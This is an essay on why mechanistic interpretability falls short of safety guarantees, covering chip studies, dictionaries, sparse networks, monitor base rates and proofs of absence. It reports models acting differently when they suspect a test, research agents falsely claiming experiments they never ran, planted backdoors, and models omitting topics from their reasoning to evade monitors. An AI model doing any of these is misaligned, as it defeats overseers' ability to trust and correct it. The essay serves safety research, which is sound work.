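(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

No part of the chip is specialised for any game, including the 186 transistors in the third row. Suppose one transistor helps the adder carry from the eights column to the sixteens column in binary, and damaging it stops the carry. Then 9 + 8 gives 1 instead of 17, while 4 + 3 still gives 7. If Donkey Kong needs the first sum to start and the other games need only small sums like the second, the damage stops only Donkey Kong. The experiment correctly shows that the game needs this transistor, but the label "Donkey Kong transistor" is wrong, because a fourth game that needs to add 12 and 10 would fail too.

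The other methods were also misleading. Some transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, as if they detected light, though the five that Jonas and Kording showed had no direct role in setting brightness. Average activity in different areas of the chip had rhythms like those of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation. A method that compresses the activity of all the transistors into a few patterns did pick out the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory, but it didn't reveal how the chip processes information.

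Researchers use similar methods to study neural networks. Forcing a transistor on is much like ablation, and the brightness test resembles labelling a neuron by the text that activates it. The Donkey Kong transistor also has a parallel in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which uses one feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 both to add and to work out the dates of journal volumes. Someone who had studied only citations might have called it a citation feature.

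### Replies to the chip study

The study divided neuroscientists. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016), which covered an early version, reports that when Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some people said they had thought of the same idea years before, while others accused him of attacking a straw man. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory thought the study made explicit what most thoughtful people already believed. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that brains have a lot of redundancy, vary in their responses and change as they learn. He added that a chip runs whatever program someone loads, whereas in a brain "the software is the hardware".

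Sejnowski's last objection also matters for neural networks. A trained network is closer to the brain than to a chip in that its weights hold what it has learned, so a part of it could be specialised for one behaviour. But a language model also follows instructions in its prompt, much as a chip runs a program. Researchers therefore have to test a part on several tasks before concluding that it has a single purpose or is a general tool.

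Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, suggests that a different experiment might have succeeded. Instead of breaking parts, a researcher could control the inputs to one transistor and watch its output, then do the same for small groups of transistors until the logic gates became clear, and then for the adder. Together with the wiring diagram, the results could produce a description that would satisfy an engineer. It is harder to choose which groups to test in a brain, because nobody knows whether it divides into modules as a chip does. Neural network researchers also disagree about whether the right unit to study is a neuron, a feature or something larger.

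*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that AI interpretability is repeating the mistake exposed by the chip study. It lists attention maps, probes and activation patching as methods that only map correlations. This criticism applies to the first two, but patching is an intervention. A better criticism would be that interventions can also mislead. Jonas and Kording intervened on every transistor and got causal results, but those results still didn't give them a useful picture of the chip.

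Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have learned more from damaging the chip if they had also controlled the program, so that the chip repeated a single operation. They also suggest searching for adders with a theory that predicts them, or using methods designed to find a hierarchy. In the study of the network that adds modulo 113, the network had only one task, and trigonometry supplied a theory that the researchers could check against the weights. Researchers have neither advantage for most of what a large language model does.

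In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) proposes using artificial networks to test neuroscience's methods. These networks resemble brains more than a chip does, and researchers can still observe and alter everything in them. However, nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, so researchers can't check a method's results as fully as they can with the chip.

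### What anatomists have that network researchers lack

Experiments are far easier on a network than on an animal. A neuroscientist can record only some neurons and eventually loses access to the subject, whereas researchers can record or change any part of a network and repeat the experiment exactly. Teams in different places can also study the same network. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Olah recalls recognising the neurons in a picture that a colleague elsewhere had posted online.

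Brains have some advantages too. *The case for radical optimism about interpretability* notes that widespread activity in a brain uses more energy, which favours keeping a computation in one place, and that brain regions have fairly consistent specialities. But a biological neuron is more complicated than an artificial one.

Anatomists' biggest advantage is that members of a species share a body plan. Researchers can identify the same neurons in every worm, so Randi's team could combine recordings from 113 worms into one map. If they found that the neuron AVE excites AVA in a few worms, they had good reason to expect it in the next. Two networks with the same design but different random starting weights lack this correspondence. Neuron 447 in one may be unrelated to neuron 447 in the other, even if both contain similar mechanisms somewhere. The networks have no common ancestor to keep their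 parts in matching places, unless developers made one network by retraining a copy of the other.

Olah and colleagues considered this problem when they first proposed studying circuits, in a passage that *Interpretability Dreams* quotes. They ask whether anyone would study more than humans and a couple of domestic animals if every species had a completely unrelated anatomy. If networks are like that, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models "and hope they stop changing every year".

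Medicine suggests that people can act usefully on partial knowledge. Surgeons set bones and tied off arteries centuries before anyone understood cells. But doctors also learned what worked by treating many patients, and later through controlled trials. People's bodies are similar enough that a result from a thousand patients usually helps doctors treat the next one.

Developers have one advantage over medical researchers: they can run a model on the same prompt with and without a change to its activations, whereas a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. But a million runs of one model are like a million tests on one patient, and can reveal a lot about that model while leaving doubts about its successor. The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

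## Why the partial findings have not become a general understanding

Researchers can explain almost everything about one small network and a few things about some very large ones. The main cases compare as follows.

| Network | Size | Unit studied | Share explained | Test applied | What it allowed people to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 1 layer, 512 neurons | Waves and neurons | 95 per cent of the variation in its scores | Deleting waves and replacing neurons with formulas | Follow the procedure forming before accuracy rose |
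| GPT-2 small, name task | 124 million weights | Attention heads | 87 per cent of one name's lead over another | Ablating the other heads | Predict that repeating both names would mislead it |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion weights | Neurons | 73 per cent of the repairable damage, one neuron at a time | Simulating neurons from descriptions | Write text that activates a chosen neuron |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Not published | Dictionary features | At least 65 per cent of the variation at one layer | Amplifying and removing features | Steer the model and find unexpected concepts |
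| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not published | Transcoder features | Some insight into a quarter of prompts tried | Swapping features | Change an answer by changing one step |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Jacobian lens | Not published | Directions for words | Under 10 per cent of the variation in activations | Swapping concepts | Notice an unspoken suspicion of a test |
| Llama 3.3 70B with planted faults | 70 billion weights | Features and directions | Not measured | Looking for known faults | Find some faults, though conversation usually found more |
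| Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release | Not published | 14 directions | Not measured | Suppressing the directions | Show that suspecting a test had improved its results |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the cases. The 95 per cent covers every question the adding network can receive, the 87 per cent covers a choice between two names in one type of sentence, and the 73 per cent covers the strong activations of single neurons. Researchers can state the procedure behind practically every answer only for the adding network. In the largest models, they have explained some individual answers and part of the activations at one point in the network.

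### Coverage

Researchers can learn little about the rest of the network from a finding about one prompt or task. They may not even learn much about the components involved, because the same weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that examines 30 per cent of a model's computations and finds no deception circuit, though there could be one in the other 70 per cent. Starting with the most suspicious parts helps only if the team can recognise them. In another of their examples, a team checks the 1,000 dictionary features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour and misses features with harmless labels that contribute to deception.

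Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a deception circuit, and that a search would find such a circuit 30 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the circuit exists is still

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.70}{0.10 \times 0.70 + 0.90} \approx 7\%.$$

"We found no deception circuit" is a much weaker claim than "none exists", because a team examines only part of a model. Nobody knows how large that part is, because nobody can list all the computations in a large model. Barez and colleagues want teams to state which parts they examined and with which tools, and to limit their claims to those parts.

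### Composition

Even an explanation of every part of a network might not explain the whole. Small errors in the explanations of the parts can add up, as they did in the attempts to prove the accuracy of small networks. Those explanations can also be wrong in ways that no one can see until they are combined.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case. Someone could invent a separate component for every text in a data set, each built to reproduce the model's output on that text. Every output would then have a short and perfectly accurate explanation, but the components would only be a lookup table. They would reveal nothing about how the model works or what it would do with a new text.

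To rule this out, explanations of different texts have to stay correct when combined. If the parts in set $S_1$ explain the output $f$ on text $x_1$, and the parts in $S_2$ explain it on $x_2$, then both sets together should still give about the right output on each:

$$f(x_1 \mid S_1) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2), \qquad f(x_2 \mid S_2) \approx f(x_2 \mid S_1 \cup S_2).$$

Suppose a network doubles its input with a single weight of 2. An analyst splits this weight into a 2 for the input 3, another 2 for the input 5, and a remainder of −2. The first part alone turns 3 into 6, and the second alone turns 5 into 10, so each part seems to explain its input perfectly. Together, these two parts make a weight of 4, which turns 3 into 12 and 5 into 20.

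Dictionaries have had trouble with composition in practice. A single dictionary already makes a model much worse at prediction, as OpenAI found with GPT-4. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, points out that tracing circuits of features requires dictionaries in several layers at once, which could make prediction even worse.

### Stand-ins

Dictionaries and transcoders are readable stand-ins for part of a model. A stand-in may produce the same outputs as the model through different steps, as the two networks that drew the same skull did. Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem. Bushnaq and colleagues add that stand-ins can carry out computations that the original could not, because they usually have much wider layers and often a different kind of unit.

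A stand-in may also lack a mechanism that the original model has. Suppose the original has one mechanism for answering honestly and another for answering deceptively, and both give the same answers on all the text used to train the stand-in. The stand-in could learn only the honest mechanism and still match the original on that text. Researchers who searched the stand-in thoroughly would correctly report that it contained no deception circuit, even though the original model had one.

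Barez and colleagues suggest testing whether corresponding changes to the stand-in and the original have the same effects, and training stand-ins to pass this test. The stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku only partly passed a similar test. Barez and colleagues also hope for a theory that would put an upper limit on how much the two computations can differ when their outputs agree to a given degree.

Cammarata would avoid the problem by studying the model's own neurons instead of a stand-in, but researchers still dispute how much a neuron's label explains.

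Researchers can also see mechanisms that aren't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. If 1,000 comparisons each have a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, they will produce about 50 false alarms. Méloux and colleagues warn that probes, dictionaries and even causal tests can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and report how uncertain it is.

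### Whether networks learn the same things

Poor coverage would matter less if findings about one network also held for others. Barez and colleagues distinguish two versions of this idea, which is called universality. In the weak version, networks learn similar procedures but may represent them differently. In the strong version, their internal representations also become similar.

Good evidence supports the weak version. Induction heads appear in many transformers, and researchers have found the sequence from Dallas to Texas to Austin in models from Anthropic, Meta and Google. Networks that add with the Clock algorithm and those that use the Pizza algorithm may follow the same general plan.

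The details vary much more between networks. Retrained copies of one small model relied on different numbers of attention heads in the name task, and only some large models seem to plan a rhyme at the line break. Support for the strong version of the claim, that different networks learn the same representations, comes mainly from measures of how similar two networks' activations are. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found those results fragile. Differences in design, training data or the course of training can lead to different representations.

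The evidence for the weak version may also look stronger than it is, because researchers often check new models for mechanisms they already know. A mechanism that exists in only one model is less likely to attract a second study. Most of the evidence concerns common, harmless tasks such as copying, arithmetic and recalling facts. Researchers have almost no confirmed cases of hidden aims that arose naturally, so nobody knows whether such aims would look alike in different models.

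How far findings generalise depends on which version of universality is true. Suppose a team spends six months finding a mechanism for deception in one model. If the strong version holds, the team might be able to use its detector on the next model with little more than a check. If only the weak version holds, the team will know what kind of mechanism to look for but will have to find it again. If neither holds, it has to start over, perhaps after the developer has already replaced the model it studied.

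### Networks with few connections

One way to get simpler circuits is to train networks in which most weights are zero. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in a thousand remained. For each of 20 simple tasks, the team then removed as much of the network as they could while preserving its ability to do the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with a similar loss. Each circuit could do its task alone, and removing it from the network badly damaged performance.

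One circuit determines whether quoted text in a program should end with a single or double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening mark, and another records which kind it is. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text. The circuit has nine connections, and its main components have only 41 in total, so the researchers who studied it think someone could have understood it without knowing the task beforehand.

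Another circuit determines whether the network closes a list with one bracket or two, by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Suppose the signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the network writes two closing brackets if the average is above 0.15. For a nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens, the average is 0.2, so the network correctly writes two closing brackets. If the list grows to 40 tokens with no more opening brackets, the average falls to 0.05 and the network wrongly writes one.

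Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit and confirmed it in the complete network. Ordinary networks of similar ability also made the error on very long lists, which is some evidence that they use a similar procedure. This is a better test of understanding than most circuits have passed, because the researchers used their explanation to find a mistake that the original task would not have shown.

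Sparse training removes the need for a stand-in, since the circuit consists of the network's own weights, but coverage is still poor. Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary networks of the same ability, and it is hard to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The team thinks sparse networks are unlikely ever to match the best models.

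The team therefore also trained sparse networks alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed a sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark, the ordinary network became much more likely to write the other type. A second, similar test had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues suggest building sparse networks for narrow but important subjects such as deception. But a sparse network connected in this way is again a stand-in for the ordinary one and may miss something in it.

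### Splitting the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues left the network as it was and split up its weights instead of its activations. They studied an ordinary language model with four layers and 67 million weights. Their method writes each table of weights $W$ as a sum of simple parts:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

Part $c$ measures how far an activation lies along the direction $v_c$, then writes a proportional amount of the direction $u_c$. Training searches for a set of parts such that only a few matter on any given text. The others must be removable in any combination, and training tests this by searching for the combinations that do the most damage. This would rule out the false explanation of the doubling network, because the part "for the input 5" would spoil the answer for 3 whenever it was left in.

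This method split the model's weights into many parts. About 10,000 were in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each token. Larger dictionaries split concepts more finely, but this method mostly didn't do so when given more parts. When the researchers varied the number of available parts eightfold, the number in use (by a slightly different count) stayed between 6,500 and 7,000.

The parts add up to the model's real weights, apart from a small remainder, so this method also avoids a stand-in. It only partly solves composition. Keeping only the parts marked as important raised the loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the model had reached after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. A brief search for damaging combinations did fairly little harm to the model's predictions, but a search eight times as long ruined them. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how resistant to such searches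 the model must be for explanations of different texts to combine correctly. They think that requiring complete resistance could exclude good explanations too.

To test the method in practice, the researchers changed one part of the model so that it would write the surprised face ":o" where it would otherwise have written another typed face, such as ":)". The edit worked, but ordinary retraining on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects, even though the researchers had picked a case that favoured the edit. They can trace which parts of the model influence one another, but they can't calculate its output from that trace alone. The model is about half the size of GPT-2 small, so nobody knows yet whether the method will work on current models, which are much larger.

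### Watching mechanisms form

A finished network doesn't show why it learned one procedure rather than another. Researchers can see when a mechanism appears by studying copies of the network saved during training. Barez and colleagues hope developers could use this to predict a new ability and intervene early. For the adding network, however, researchers knew which signs to look for only after they had studied the finished version.

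This approach could help explain universality by showing which differences in data or starting weights lead to different mechanisms. It does little to improve coverage, because researchers have to examine many versions of a network instead of one. A mechanism can also change after it forms, as happened in one training run on the name task.

A more basic difficulty, too, is saying what a circuit is. The blogger CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, began by asking how circuits might compete to survive during training, and concluded that the field first needs a clearer account of what they are. Without one, it is hard to say when a circuit first appeared or whether two networks have the same one.

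### Research agents

AI systems can examine far more components than people can. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) automated the study of single weights. Their program sets a weight to zero and records where the network's predictions change most. A language model then writes up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, each as a short piece of code.

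To test a rule, the program removes the weight everywhere except where the rule applies. If $L_0$ is the normal loss, $L_{\varnothing}$ the loss without the weight and $L_{\text{rule}}$ the loss in this test, then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rule}} - L_0}{L_{\varnothing} - L_0}.$$

If the three losses are 2.00, 2.10 and 2.02, the rule recovers 80 per cent of the weight's effect. A rule passes if it recovers at least 75 per cent and its opposite recovers no more than 25 per cent. A rule may apply to at most half of all positions, which excludes answers such as "always".

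| Network | Weights explained, same text (per cent) | Weights explained, reliably on new text (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code | 37.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, trained on stories | 21.4 | 9.6 |
| Ordinary, trained on stories | 13.2 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, ordinary | 12.0 | 0.4 |

The figures are shares of the non-zero weights sampled from the neuron layers. Sparse networks did much better, but most of their weights still had no reliable explanation. In Pythia-70m, rules appeared to explain 12 per cent of the weights when checked only on the original text, but nearly all of those rules failed the stricter test on ten new samples of text. Even a successful rule explains only when a weight matters and does not show what the weight contributes.

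Agents that run whole studies need checking too. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes agents that claimed to have done ablations when their code showed they had not. The speaker's system checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same results when repeated and whether its findings extend to new cases. But the speaker acknowledges that nobody yet has the tools to evaluate checking systems like this one. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* gives an optimistic view of automating interpretability, provided that programs can verify the results, but predicts that simple automation will help only with problems that have a well-specified goal.

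Agents reduce the human labour needed to label all the parts of a model, but even a label for every neuron wouldn't explain how the neurons work together. When agents use dictionaries or transcoders, they are also studying approximations of the model, so their explanations may not be true of the model itself.

Some researchers have turned to more limited goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith, Nanda and colleagues (2025) write that their team at Google DeepMind has moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now chooses problems it thinks matter directly for making advanced AI go well, and measures its progress by experiment.

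## How much understanding safety requires

Whether these more limited goals are enough depends on what someone wants to claim about a model. Showing that a model has a particular problem requires far less understanding than ruling it out. The table ranks five kinds of claim, starting with the easiest to support.

| Claim | What researchers have to know | Achieved by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The model has this problem | One internal signal that a second test confirms | Yes, several times |
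| A monitor will catch this problem in use | A signal that nearly always accompanies the problem and rarely appears without it | For some well-defined problems |
| This change will fix the behaviour | What else the change affects | Often for the behaviour, seldom for the side effects |
| The model will behave well in situations nobody has tried | The procedure behind the behaviour | In small networks, for narrow tasks |
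| The model has no mechanism for this danger | Every part that could contribute to one | Not for any large language model |

### Finding one problem

One confirmed example is enough to show that a problem exists. A tool for finding such examples can be wrong most of the time and still be useful, because someone will check each lead by other means. If a tool produces 20 leads, only one of which is right, and each takes an hour to check, the auditor still finds the problem within 20 hours.

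Smith, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind use Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their main example. The audit showed that the model's suspicion that it was being tested had improved its results. Smith and colleagues stress how little Anthropic's researchers knew about what was happening inside the model. No method did better than a direction calculated from a single pair of prompts, not even dictionaries, despite years of work on them. The researchers could tell that the original results were misleading without knowing the size of the effect, which remains uncertain.

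Anthropic's goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 is much more demanding. The scan that Amodei hopes for would also find vulnerabilities to jailbreaks and many other flaws. He argues that behaviour is poor evidence of deceit, because asking a model whether it is deceptive is like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He also thought in 2025 that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He thinks the work can be useful before it is complete, because every advance lets developers find more problems.

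The goal is to find most of a model's problems, but nobody can calculate what share a method finds without a list of all of them. Such a list exists only for planted faults, and results on those fall well short of the goal. In the audit of 56 models with planted behaviours, the best set of tools led an agent to the right answer in 58 per cent of investigations, and those tools worked through conversation with the model. METR's reviewers also found Anthropic's evidence far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. As 2027 begins, developers can find some problems by looking inside a model, but they can't show that they find most of them, and another year of similar progress seems unlikely to change that.

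### Watching for a known problem

A monitor has to judge every conversation, and nearly all of them are harmless. Suppose a company handles a million conversations, of which 100 involve a particular kind of misuse. A probe on the model's activations detects 99 per cent of the bad cases and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the others. It correctly flags 99 conversations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of 999,900, or about 10,000. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore

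$$\frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 1\%.$$

For even half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times lower.

Common test scores can hide this. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared language models used as monitors with probes and with simple classifiers based on word frequencies. The simpler methods did better on six of nine tasks. Their main score multiplies the share of positive cases a method catches by the share of negative cases it does not flag. They chose it because both kinds of case mattered equally in their tasks, and it is a sensible way to compare methods. However, the probe in the example above would score 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98, even though 99 of every 100 alarms are false.

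A probe is therefore better suited to first screening than to final decisions. It needs little extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. A company can apply it to every conversation and send only the flagged ones, about 1 per cent of the total, to a slower check. If the second check keeps 95 per cent of the real cases and 1 per cent of the false alarms, about 94 real cases and 100 false ones remain, which a few people could read in a day or two. But this works only if the two checks make different mistakes. For example, both may flag a user's spy novel as a real plot.

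The company's response to an alarm also matters. Blocking 10,000 innocent users to stop 99 guilty ones would be hard to defend, but sending 10,000 conversations to another program takes fairly little computing power.

Measuring the two error rates also requires very different evidence. If a probe flags none of 30,000 harmless conversations, which are easy to collect, the company can be about 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000. To be equally confident that the probe detects at least 99 per cent of bad cases, the company would have to test it on about 300 confirmed cases without a miss. It could collect that many cases of common kinds of misuse, but not of hidden aims that arose during training.

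Developers can use a monitor without knowing much about the mechanism behind a problem, but they need to know that the signal it detects will still accompany the problem when circumstances change. Smith and colleagues imagine a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives people strategically.

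Nanda's hopes for monitoring are modest. According to a summary by Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, Nanda thinks that picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time should help people to "muddle through", provided that other techniques fill the gaps. But misses are often systematic. The dictionary feature for words that start with S, for example, never activated on "short". A monitor that failed in this way could miss a dangerous concept every time a model used it, whereas one that missed the concept at random 10 per cent of the time would miss all of ten separate uses only once in ten billion cases.

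### Changing a behaviour

Developers constantly use training to change models' behaviour without knowing how the models produce it. A change to the internals can work just as well without a full explanation, but finding out what else it changed is much harder. When researchers steered models towards honesty in the audits of planted faults, the models confessed to faults they didn't have. Most of the methods researchers tested for removing hazardous knowledge from models seemed to hide it instead.

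A monitor makes this problem worse if developers train the model to stop setting it off. The alarms would then stop whether the model learned to stop the bad behaviour or learned to do it without producing the signal.

The pragmatic approach of Smith, Nanda and colleagues starts from such practical problems. A team picks a goal that would help advanced AI go well, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. It then finds a task on current models that tracks progress towards the goal, and tries the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning. The DeepMind team thinks it would have learned faster in 2024 if it had worked this way. It spent much of that year on sparse autoencoders and reduced their reconstruction error, but didn't know how low the error had to be for the autoencoders to be useful.

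Smith and colleagues give several reasons why they think near-complete reverse-engineering is far off. Dictionaries still have large errors, and backup components make experiments harder to interpret. Models also now work through long chains of steps and use outside tools, so an explanation of one pass through the network covers less of what they do. Smith and colleagues don't want all ambitious work to stop, but they would judge it by what it lets people do.

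*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises a good objection to this. It argues that if researchers always compare work on internals with less demanding methods that ignore them, only the work that wins the comparison will survive, and that may not be the work that produced understanding. A commenter on the essay by Smith and colleagues adds that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, especially if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. Another commenter replies that nearly all progress comes from small improvements. The pragmatic standard is the right one for changing a particular behaviour, because researchers can measure whether the change worked. The objection has more force for the claims further down the table, where someone has to know why a method works before relying on it in new conditions.

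Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, would go further and abandon most analysis of small components. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he compares AI models to the weather, which nobody predicts by following single molecules. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind takes up less than a kilobyte, so it has to leave out nearly everything. He thinks that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, it should have been possible to build a much smaller model. He recommends working from the top down, studying behaviour and patterns of activity across many neurons. He and others have steered such patterns to make models more honest and harder to jailbreak.

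The Sonnet 4.5 audit partly supports him, since its most effective tool was a direction in the activations rather than a circuit. But his argument that simplified explanations lose the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones, also counts against his alternative. A direction for honesty is a simplified description too, and it could work on thousands of ordinary questions but fail on the one kind of lie that matters. In Hewitt's experiments, adding two steering directions produced a third, unrelated behaviour, which shows how surprising the exceptions can be. The comparison of terabytes with a paragraph also applies only to explanations of a whole model. Researchers can explain a single behaviour much more briefly, and often that is all they need.

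### Predicting behaviour in new situations

A developer who relies on a model needs it to behave well on inputs that nobody has tested. More testing helps only if the untested inputs resemble the tested ones in the ways that affect the model's behavior, and it is hard to know which ways those are without knowing the procedure the model follows. Researchers could predict that repeating both names would cause GPT-2 small to make mistakes because they knew that its procedure relied on detecting repetition.

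Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 and its sparse networks, makes this the centre of his case for complete understanding. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) compares two ways of fixing a program. A programmer can make it print messages at various points and guess from those what went wrong, or can use a debugger, which shows the program's full state at each step. Programmers who switch to the debugger often discover wrong assumptions they had not noticed making. Gao thinks testing a model's behaviour is like printing messages, particularly when checking whether the model is scheming.

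His other argument is about future models, which may be very different from today's. Someone who fixes a program by changing settings until it works can't tell which later change will break it again. Developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when the reason no longer applies.

Gao admits that the field is a long way from this. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests he and his colleagues can think of, so they have to use weaker ones. One of the strict tests would replace a model's activations with values simulated from written explanations and check that the model still works as well. He finds the zeros useful because they leave a lot of room to measure progress. He also sees progress since the study of the name circuit, which had 26 attention heads. His team's sparse networks do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen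 neurons and attention channels (small parts of heads). But his team trained those networks to be simple, whereas the name circuit came from GPT-2, an ordinary network, so the comparison favors the new method. He hopes that researchers will next build a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, a model from 2018, and learn from it how to explain larger models.

Other critics doubt that even complete knowledge of a large model would let people predict its behavior. An astronomer can calculate the Earth's position a million years from now without working through every day in between. Some systems seem to allow no such shortcut, a property called computational irreducibility, and the only way to find out what they will do is to let them run. Ecosystems and capable AI systems acting in a complicated world are likely examples. On this view, researchers can still predict general tendencies, just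 as they can use the gas laws to calculate pressure without tracking individual molecules, but those predictions will be limited in scope.

There is probably no way to work out the exact wording of Claude's next answer with less computation than running Claude. But safety usually depends on something coarser, such as whether the model will delete evidence, and shortcuts exist for some questions of that kind. Researchers have written compact proofs about networks that pick the largest of four numbers, and Gao's team used a circuit to predict a mistake that a model makes with long lists. Both results concern very small systems, and nobody knows whether there is a similar shortcut for predicting honesty in a large model.

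Running the model to see what it does isn't always possible either. A developer can't safely test whether a model would copy itself onto the internet by giving it a real chance to do so, and the model may recognise a simulated chance as a test. Predictions from the model's internals would be most useful in these situations, but this is also where researchers have the fewest ways to check them.

### Showing that a danger is absent

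Behavioural tests can put an upper bound on how often a model does harm. If a million test runs produce no harmful action, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3 in a million, so long as real use resembles the tests. That still allows up to 3,000 harmful actions in a billion conversations. If the model can distinguish tests from real use, the bound may not apply to real use.

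Evidence from the internals could in principle do better, because a mechanism exists whether or not anything has triggered it. But researchers would need to examine every part that could contribute, and do so in the model itself, since a readable stand-in could lack the mechanism. One commenter argues against Gao that a person can't hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that looking up only the details relevant to one question doesn't help, because a complete answer has to show that nothing elsewhere in the model would change it. The commenter still wants the ambitious work to continue, partly because it may carry over better to future systems, but considers its stated goal unattainable.

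Nanda has reached a similar conclusion about his own field. He is quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* as saying that there are too many complexities for researchers to give "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want from interpretability".

The Alignment Research Center, where Jacob Hilton works, is trying a formal approach that doesn't require a person to hold the whole explanation in mind. The centre looks for mathematical arguments that estimate what a network will typically do, whereas a strict proof must allow for the worst case in everything unexplained. Such an argument treats quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise.

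In the earlier example of a 3-point lead and 100 small errors, a strict proof could not guarantee the answer. If the errors are independent and equally likely to raise or lower the lead, they will change the answer only about once in a thousand cases. For many purposes, that estimate is far more useful than a failed proof.

However, a hidden aim could be exactly the case where the errors are related. Someone who planted a backdoor would want a hundred small effects to cancel out on ordinary inputs and add up when the trigger appears. An argument that treats these effects as unrelated would miss the backdoor unless someone found the connection between them. The commenter on Gao's essay used to be more hopeful about arguments of this kind, but now thinks that backup heads, and heads that work against the right answer, make such arguments difficult in practice.

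If nobody can show that a danger is absent, developers have to guard against it. Barez and colleagues therefore treat the study of internals as one method to combine with behavioural tests and other safeguards. If three safeguards each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions, and their misses are unrelated, only 1 dangerous action in 1,000 gets past all three. But if a shared weakness lets 5 per cent of dangerous actions past all three, the figure is at least 50 in 1,000. A method that reads activations is valuable mainly because it may fail in different cases from a method that reads text. An objection is that it also takes money and people away from the other safeguards, which Barez and colleagues include among the risks.

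### Models that write down less of their reasoning

One of those other safeguards has become weaker. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and companies use other AI models to monitor this reasoning for problems. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews to explain how such oversight might erode. The report divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards.

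In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind this finding, reported that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) ("AI learns to do 'mental arithmetic' and evade monitoring?") reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved maths problems that would take a student who is good at competitions about 40 minutes. The best model tested before it had solved only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a given topic out of their written reasoning when told to, though they had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute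 has no figures for how often models leave topics out without being told.

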